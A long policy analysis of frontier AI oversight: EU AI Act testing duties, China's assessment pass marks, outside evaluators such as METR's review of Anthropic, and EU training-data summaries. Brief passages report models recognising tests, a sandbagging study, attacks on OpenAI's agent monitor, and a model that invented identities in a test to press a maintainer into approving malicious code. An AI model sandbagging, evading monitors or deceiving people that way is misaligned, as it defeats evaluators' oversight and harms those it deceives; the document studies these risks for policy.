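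The EU's arrangement, as it exists on paper, is probably the best. It uses a fairly low computation threshold to flag models and allows models below the threshold to be designated individually. A provider whose model meets the threshold may argue that the model is harmless. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission rejects that argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a weak argument does not delay them.

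### How a safety test works

To find out whether its new model would help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon, a company first narrows that harm to a scenario people can test. The scenario specifies who the attacker is, what they already know, and which step they need help with. A scenario that is too narrow can leave out dangerous abilities. For example, a company that tests only for written instructions will miss a model's ability to look at a photograph of a failed experiment and explain what went wrong.

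The company then sets a danger level, which it should do before seeing any results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. It also describes a test for one of these abilities, in which novices attempt a simulation of the key steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare the two groups' success rates.

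People can disagree about whether a model is dangerous even when the danger level is clearly defined. Suppose the company decides that a model is dangerous if it at least doubles novices' success rate. It recruits two groups of 40 novices, and 4 succeed without the model and 10 with it, so the success rate has more than doubled. But groups this small leave a wide margin of error, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 31 percentage points. One reader could call the model dangerous and another could call the study inconclusive. The company has to say before the test how certain it must be, and whether it will treat the model as dangerous if the result is unclear.

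Next, testers try to find the most the model can do. They work with a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, give it tools and plenty of time, and sometimes train it further on the task. Attackers with months to spare will use the same methods, so a low score after a few hours of simple questions is weak evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

The model may also recognise the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model they tried would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, against 92% for the human comparison group. This matters only if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *AI Sandbagging*, Van der Weij and colleagues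 (2024) found that models told to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge could do so while keeping their scores on general questions. The experiment doesn't show that models choose to hide abilities without being told to, but it does mean that a low score doesn't prove a model lacks an ability. Testers can make tests look more like real use, compare the results with records of what the model does for customers, and train the model on the task to see whether its score jumps.

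Tests can also be too easy. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations" for AI research, according to Anthropic's report on the model, quoted in the newsletter *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026). Anthropic's next-best evidence was a set of estimates of how much the model raised productivity, which ranged from 30% to 700% (lifearchitect, 2026). A company can no longer use easy tests to show that a model is safe once the model scores highly on them, although high scores do not prove that it is dangerous. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes the same problem across the field, including in the evaluator METR's suite of long tasks.

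Once testers know what the model can do without safeguards, they restore the safeguards and try to get past them. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters that block suspicious requests, and checks on who is using the service. A filter that stops 99% of harmful requests still lets through 100 out of 10,000, and a determined attacker can keep rephrasing. If the company plans to publish the weights, testing the safeguards is much less useful, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove them.

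Estimating the remaining risk takes more guesswork than the earlier steps, because laboratory tests can't measure how many people will attempt an attack. Suppose 1,000 people a year try, the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, and safeguards stop nine in ten from getting its help. The model then adds 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every fifty years. If 10,000 people try and safeguards stop only half, it adds one every year. The second estimate is fifty times higher, although the model and its measured ability are the same.

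In the final step, the company decides whether to release the model fully, limit it to certain customers, remove some tools, strengthen the safeguards and test again, or withhold it. According to Fortune (2026), a leaked Anthropic draft described a plan to give its model Mythos first to organisations that defend computer systems, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. The process fails here if the people deciding have already promised customers a launch date.

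### What Article 55 and the Code require

Article 55 of the AI Act makes parts of this process compulsory for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce risks that may stem from developing the models, placing them on the market or using them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Free and open-source models are not exempt. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, though models already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply.

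The article does not set a danger level, specify any tests or bar a release after a bad result. Most of that detail is in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice. Providers may rely on the Code until the EU has a formal technical standard.

The chapter requires signatories to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must set measurable risk levels based largely on capabilities, and allow a safety margin. Evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Signatories also commit to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

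Signatories run lighter tests at set points during development and complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market. By then they must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. If a company is acting in good faith and submits an interim report, the full report may follow up to 15 working days later.

The Code also requires companies to name who is responsible for this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this commitment, which divides responsibility into overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do this work.

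The rules on internal use are less clear. EU duties mostly depend on "placing on the market", and the Commission's *General FAQ* says that this can include internal use if the model is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The Commission's earlier *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) goes further and says that the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market, so a laboratory that uses an unreleased model for AI research could argue that the model is excluded. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

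SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Normally every three months, large developers must send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally.

### China's pass marks

China has compulsory testing with a stated pass mark. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, explains how to do the assessment. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5%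 of a sample that it should answer.

An official can check every one of those numbers, and a service that fails cannot lawfully launch. This makes the Chinese test much closer to a checkable duty than Article 55 is. But it measures something different: what the service says, including whether it offends against "core socialist values", discriminates or infringes people's rights. A model could pass even if it could break into a hospital's computers. The 2023 rules also exclude systems that a company does not offer to the public, such as a powerful model it uses only internally.

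South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European approach. It requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of the most advanced systems, and to report the results to the government. Its training-computation threshold is 10²⁶ operations, so it may miss the same efficient models as SB 53.

Counting a model's acceptable answers is also easier than measuring how much it would help someone build a weapon. Regulators can set a pass mark for acceptable answers because the test is easy to repeat and they can read the answers themselves. A pass mark for dangerous capabilities would rely on tests that researchers are still redesigning, and within months a model might become too capable for them to measure.

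### Who fixes the danger level

Under the Seoul commitments, SB 53 and the Code, the company decides what level of risk is too great. The practical arguments for this are that the company has most of the expertise and can change a test in a week. Ziosi and colleagues also describe a dilemma in which acting too early entrenches bad policies and acting too late leaves society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime.

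However, the company earns money from a release, while the people it could harm have no say. A cautious company may also lose customers to one that sets a higher risk threshold. Governments do not let airlines decide what risk of a crash is acceptable, and it is hard to see why an AI developer should decide what increase in a stranger's chances of making a pathogen is acceptable.

Separating two questions about the level would resolve part of the dispute. How much harm a society will tolerate is a political question, which legislators have begun to answer, as California did when it defined catastrophic risk. Companies can propose an answer to the technical question of which test result corresponds to that harm, as long as an authority can reject it.

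It is harder to decide whether a bad result must stop a release. If nothing follows from a bad result, the test is only publicity. An automatic stop removes the temptation to explain a result away, but it also gives companies a reason to test badly, because a test that misses a dangerous ability won't trigger the stop. It could also hold back dangerous abilities that are useful, such as finding security holes, which can help defenders close them.

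Under the Code, a signatory that judges a risk unacceptable may not proceed, but the signatory makes that judgement itself. The Commission can later demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but this helps much less once other people have copies of its weights. A bad result should therefore at least suspend the release until someone outside the company has reviewed the safeguards. The company could still release a capable model, but it would first have to persuade someone who does not profit from it that the safeguards are adequate. This would delay releases, sometimes unnecessarily.

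### A testing duty built from existing texts

Most of the wording for such a duty already exists. The table's time limits for sending results and for the authority's reply are new and are only examples.

| Element | Draft wording | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any company that trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or whose model the authority designates because of its capabilities. The company notifies the authority within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold | AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 |
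| What | For each of the Code's four risks, the company states a danger level and the test result that would reach it, before testing begins. It tests the model first without safeguards, using the tools and effort of a capable attacker, and then with them | Article 55; the Code; the Seoul promise to set thresholds |
| When it applies | Before anyone outside the company gains access, except to test the model, and before staff use it for anything else. The duty applies again after any change that could raise the risk | The Code's assessment before release; SB 53's attention to internal use |
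| Deadline | The authority has the results 20 working days before that access or use begins | The Code's report to the AI Office, moved earlier |
| Evidence | The company submits its computation estimate with the working, the test methods, all results including failed and abandoned tests, and any sign that the model recognised a test. A named senior manager signs the file | The Commission's guidelines on computation; the Code's report and its rules on responsibility |
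| Consequence | If a result reaches a danger level, or the file is incomplete, the company does not release or use the model until the authority accepts in writing that the safeguards are adequate. The authority answers within 30 working days and gives reasons | The Seoul promise not to deploy above a threshold; the Code's rule on acceptable risk, with the authority making the judgement |

States could adopt this wording in a treaty, with each naming its own authority. They would need to agree on whether one country's acceptance counts in another. Otherwise, a developer would file in the country whose authority had the fewest staff. The 30-day limit protects companies from an office that never answers. It also requires the office to have people who can find the flaws in a file within that time, and most of the people who can do that now work for the developers.

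## Outside evaluators and auditors

Companies run most safety tests on their own models and decide for themselves what the results mean. An external evaluator is a person or body outside the company that tests its models or examines its safety practices. External evaluators are also called "auditors", although their work varies a great deal. Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by 31 December, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. What an auditor can find out depends on its assignment and on what the company lets it see.

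### Testing, checking and certifying

Through the public interface, an evaluator gets the same access as any customer, with all the filters switched on. That is enough to test whether the filters stop an ordinary user, but the evaluator needs a version without safeguards to find out what a patient attacker could get from the model. Access to the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, also helps because these notes can show that the model has recognised a test. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

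Outside testers need access to early versions of a model as well as the final one. Early access gives them more time, but the version they study may differ from the one customers get. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that outside testers of its o3 model received both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final candidates for launch.

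Even a perfect test of a model cannot show whether the company follows its own safety framework or whether its published claims about risk are sound. To check these, an evaluator needs internal records and interviews with staff. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using some non-public material and found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that a reader with only the summary would have struggled to find. METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

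Evaluators can also check whether a company's safeguards work. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems. METR has not verified the fixes, and doing so would require an outside evaluator to have access again.

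Certifying a company means declaring that it meets a standard someone else wrote. A certifier would need all the access described so far, because it vouches for the company as a whole. The Paris signatories promised third-party evaluation, but there is no settled standard yet for the most severe risks, so evaluators have little to measure companies against.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, so outsiders should produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. This is a good argument against issuing certificates now. It is a weaker argument against checking whether a company follows its own rules, since some of those are specific enough for outsiders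 to identify violations.

### Who chooses, who pays, who cuts and who publishes

A company that chooses its evaluator can pick a lenient one and not invite back one that was too critical. Paying the evaluator gives the company similar influence. If the company can cut parts of the report, readers may get the conclusion without the evidence, and if it can block publication, they may never learn that a critical report exists. The main arrangements of late 2026 differ on these points.

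| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who may cut the report | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free model use from Anthropic | Anthropic, within narrow limits | METR, with no veto for Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | OpenAI | METR takes no money from AI companies | OpenAI, to protect confidential information | The assessors, though OpenAI may ask for a delay |
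| UK AI Security Institute | The institute decides what to test, and the developer decides whether to give access | Taxpayers | Depends on the terms agreed with the developer | The institute |
| AI Office, under the AI Act | The AI Office, which may appoint outside experts | The EU | No company, though officials must protect trade secrets | The AI Office, which has no duty to publish |

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access". 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, on company hardware and in a company workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

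The new terms are an improvement. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review it had agreed to do under the old terms, and Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted nothing. But even an unused veto does harm, because readers can't tell whether the reviews they see are the only ones.

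Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners who work full time inside large banks. The access is similar, but Anthropic invited METR and can stop inviting it, whereas bank examiners work for a government supervisor and the bank cannot remove them.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had chosen four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. The scope matters as much as the right to publish, because an assessor can write freely only about what it has examined. Apollo had already examined GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in the summer, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

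Government institutes do not depend on AI companies for money but can depend on them for access to models. The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it tests what developers agree to share, and a developer that expects a bad result can refuse. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published their methods in detail (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

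Only the AI Office can insist on access to a model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model itself to investigate systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the provider's information is not enough. It may ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code, and a provider that refuses can face a fine. Its weak point is expertise. The AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks, and the UK institute is among METR's funders, according to METR. A government's evaluation and METR's may therefore be less independent of each other than they look.

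### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. If models help to build their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time for testing and safeguards. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

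METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

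The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

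Outsiders can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks that might slow research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this finding because Anthropic removed the analysis behind it.

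Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential material that might help rival developers move faster. This reason has merit, because if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing material that enables it is dangerous too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell which motive led to a particular cut. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz says he would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give the evidence to people who can act on it without revealing it to competitors.

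The assessment also allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less certain, as Brinsa describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

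Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. The small difference between a 1.97-fold and a twofold speedup therefore matters, and a company just below its own threshold has a reason to round down.

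In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the project, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the line for dramatic acceleration. In the same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's report may have hastened the disclosure, but a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors.

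Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The public knows this because METR disclosed it, but METR could not make Anthropic reinstate the check.

### Objections to outside evaluation

Any outsider who learns a company's valuable secrets might leak them. To limit who knows what, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff discuss unreleased models only by codename (METR, 2026). An evaluator can also read everything without publishing it, then report on whether the company's redactions are reasonable. METR did this in March 2026, when it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR (2026) judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. Trade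 secrets are therefore a much stronger reason to limit what evaluators publish than to limit what they see.

Hackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near misses. The tests carry risks too. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities during a UK AI Security Institute test to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute's investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

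Having evaluators work on the company's own machines, as METR's team does at Anthropic, reduces the risk from hackers because less data leaves the company. But it also lets the company see what the evaluators are doing and switch off their access. For most work, that is probably acceptable if the evaluators keep their notes and drafts elsewhere.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks and covered one question about one company. Repeating it every quarter at each of the six companies in the White House accord would take about 660 person-weeks a year, or roughly fourteen people working full time. That estimate excludes other tests, such as whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its network of evaluators. Money may not be the main obstacle, at least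 for METR, the best-known group, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Training new evaluators takes longer than raising money, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it still needs access that only the companies can give, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

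The best evidence that METR resists this pressure is that it has published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. METR had not set out to reach that result, and according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration. Publishing the evidence also makes it easier to see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly, as Cotra points out. That protection is weakest where it matters most, when the evidence is heavily redacted, because redaction hides the evaluator's mistakes along with the company's secrets. A law should not depend on every future evaluator being as willing to resist pressure as METR. Letting someone other than the company choose the evaluator would solve more of the problem than any conflict-of-interest policy.

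### An evaluation duty that can be checked

The draft below covers testing models and checking a company against its own rules. The figures are only examples.

1. **Who:** Any company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or whose model the national authority has designated because of its capabilities.
2. **What:** The company admits an outside evaluator, which tests its most capable model and checks whether the company has followed its safety framework. The authority chooses the evaluator from a public list and pays it from a fee charged to the company. Nobody may take part who has held shares in the company, worked for it or sought a job there in the past two years.
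3. **When it applies:** Once a year, whether or not the company has released anything, and covering models that only its own staff use.
4. **Deadline:** The company gives access within 10 working days of the authority's request. The evaluator sends its full report to the authority within 90 days of getting access and publishes a version 30 days later.
5. **Evidence:** The evaluator gets the model without safeguards, its raw reasoning, internal test records, and private interviews with staff whom the evaluator selects. It keeps a log of every request, with each refusal and the reason for it. The public version marks every cut and states whether a finding depends on it.
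6. **Consequence:** If the company refuses a request or drops an agreed check, the evaluator publishes that fact and the authority can fine the company for each day until it complies. The authority also settles disputes about cuts, which the company may request only to protect trade secrets or to withhold help from attackers.

Under this wording, Anthropic could have kept its estimates of algorithmic progress from competitors, but an authority would have seen them. The company would have risked a fine by dropping the check on computing power.

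The duty requires a lot of trust in the authority. A government that wanted to favour its national AI company could list only weak evaluators, so states that adopt the wording in a treaty should allow an evaluator from another member state to join each assessment. Some governments will resist this on national security grounds, particularly where a company also works for the armed forces. For models that raise this concern, a state could limit the foreign evaluator to the published version and the log of refusals, from which the evaluator could at least see how much the company had kept back.

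## Publishing what a model was trained on

A novelist who suspects that a company trained its model on her books depends on what the company publishes, because she can't read its records in confidence as outside evaluators can. Since August 2025, EU law has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. California has had a similar rule since January 2026.

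### Who could use the information

A website owner who finds her domain in a summary of training data, with the name of the crawler (the program that copied her pages), can block that crawler, ask for a licence or go to court. The summary does not establish whether the copying was lawful. A chatbot user who learns that the company trains on conversations can use his rights under data protection law or stop typing in medical details. A hospital in Warsaw can check whether the data included much Polish before it relies on a model to talk to patients.

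Researchers want to know whether a model was trained on test questions, because a high score may then show only that it memorised the answers. Anyone who knows which datasets a company used, and in which versions, can search them for the questions. AI researchers and two advocacy groups made this point to a US appeals court in July 2026, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They also said that undisclosed data can conceal personal information and illegal material.

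A summary of training data can help one of these people and be useless to another, because the website owner needs web addresses, the hospital needs to know which languages the data covers, and the researcher needs something she can download and search.

### The EU template, field by field

Companies must use a form set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, but not material that a finished model looks up while answering a question.

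| Field | What the company must state | What it need not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Types and amount of data | Whether it used text, images, audio, video or something else, with one of three size bands for each; the kinds of content, the languages and the latest collection date | Exact amounts, or the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset, with a link | The names of smaller ones, which it describes in general terms |
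| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rights holders, and for which types of data | Who the rights holders are, and which works they licensed |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones that are already publicly known | The names of the rest, which it describes in general terms |
| Crawled websites | The crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages or works |
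| User data | Whether it used conversations with its models or data from its other products, and which products | How much it used |
| Synthetic data (text or images made by AI) | The models that produced the data, by name if they are on the market | How much it used |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books or answers written by hired workers | Names and amounts |
| Opt-outs and illegal content | How it respected rights holders' opt-outs and removed illegal material | Details of its internal practices |

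The top size band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", and most large models now fall in it. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a small open model from Hugging Face is in the same band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The band doesn't distinguish a company that used 12 trillion tokens from one that used 50 trillion.

The rule on public datasets has a bigger gap. A dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets of that type that the company used. If those datasets contain 10 trillion tokens of text, the company has to name only those with more than 300 billion. A collection of 200,000 books, at 100,000 tokens each, has 20 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the total. The company does not have to name it, although it is probably the dataset that novelists most want to know about.

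The domain list is more useful. Companies must name the top 10% of the domains they crawled, so one that crawled five million would name 500,000, enough to include any big newspaper but perhaps not a local historian's blog. Small companies must name only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission recommends but does not require that companies tell the owner of an unlisted site, on request, whether they used it.

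The Commission asks for little information about licensed data on the grounds that the rights holders signed the contracts and so already know about it. This reasoning works for a publisher that negotiated its own deal, but less well for a photographer whose agency licensed a million pictures in bulk. In *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025), the European Federation of Journalists, which had repeatedly called for more detail, joined media and creative groups in criticising the final template.

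A company must publish the summary by the time it places the model on the EU market. If it trains the model further on data that changes the summary, it must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. As with the testing duties, companies have until August 2027 to comply for models from before August 2025. The European Commission can fine a non-compliant company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a company filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the company used a particular book.

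### Grading the summaries

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned the template into 242 checks, such as whether the company gave its name and whether it gave contact details. An evaluator marks each check as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and a second person verifies the marks. Important checks carry more weight. The marks determine two grades, each from A+ to F. The transparency grade measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade measures whether people can find and understand the information, so that they can act on it.

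The evaluators had no access to the training data, so a summary could contain false statements and still score well. They also graded optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward companies that volunteered more information, so a low grade does not prove a breach of the law. They had not yet tested the method with the authors, regulators and companies who would use the results.

The overall grade is an average of eight sections, only one of which covers crawled data. A summary with full marks in the other seven and no information about crawled websites would score 87.5%, a B+ on the study's scale. For a website owner, the mark for the crawled data section matters more than the overall grade.

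When the study's search ended in January 2026, it had found five summaries, and Microsoft had not labelled one of those as a summary under the AI Act. There were none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Two of the study's authors work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which keeps the assessment going online. By December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, of which it had graded 64. These are some of the results:

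| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | 2 | C+ to B | C+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |

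Pleias is a small French developer of open models, and the Swiss AI Initiative is a public research project. Most of the best-known companies get about a C for transparency and between a C and a D+ for usefulness.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes what was wrong with the published summaries in August. None of the companies had named the websites they crawled, although the template explicitly requires a list. Most said they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but not which of its dated editions, so nobody could look up which pages they had used. Mistral left out the names of its crawlers, which site owners need to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

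### Two answers to the same question

The template asks companies whether they used public datasets and, if so, which large ones. The Swiss AI Initiative got full marks in this section for the first version of its model Apertus. Microsoft's document for its model Phi-4 got 3.7% for transparency and zero for usefulness. Microsoft did not answer the question about whether it had used public data. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, it replied instead that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". However, Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so its summary is not due until 2027.

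OpenAI has no such excuse for GPT-6 Astra, which is a new model. Under private third-party datasets, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* refers to data "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts" and adds that OpenAI complied with the law. The template tells companies to describe the nature of this content, such as whether it includes personal data or copyrighted work, and its languages where relevant. OpenAI described neither. It had already given the same answer, apart from the model's name, in its *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*.

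Developers can also disclose more than the form requires. In its *Apertus 1.5* (2026) summary, the Swiss AI Initiative ticked the top size band for text and also gave the actual figure, 17 trillion tokens. The developers added that the data came mainly from web documents in over 1,000 languages, and that they had filtered it to respect robots.txt, a file in which site owners tell crawlers what not to access.

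Even the Swiss team's summary at first got almost no marks for its section on crawled data, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* page. Its overall grades were C for transparency and C+ for usefulness, rising to B+ and A+ by December. The lab regrades summaries when developers update them, so grades can change.

### What the rising count shows

The lab found five summaries in January, 39 by 7 August and 80 by December. The threat of fines probably explains much of the first jump. The duty had applied to new models for a year before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and for months the largest companies did very little about it. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began and described the training data in a single sentence, which Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes in full. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI filed summaries before enforcement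 began, and by 7 August the lab also had summaries from Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

The growth since August is harder to interpret. Companies have released many new models, each of which may need a summary. The EU keeps no register, so the lab has to search help pages and file repositories for summaries, and some of the increase must come from searching longer. Of the 16 summaries still ungraded in December, 12 were Microsoft's. Several cover old models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, that didn't need summaries until 2027. Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing early, but the batch inflates the count.

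The number of models that the lab judged to be missing a required summary also grew, from 20 in August to 46 in December. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 and Anthropic for six. Of all the summaries the lab had found or thought were due, about 66% existed in August and 63% in December. Those percentages are rough, because one summary can cover several models, but they don't indicate that companies are catching up.

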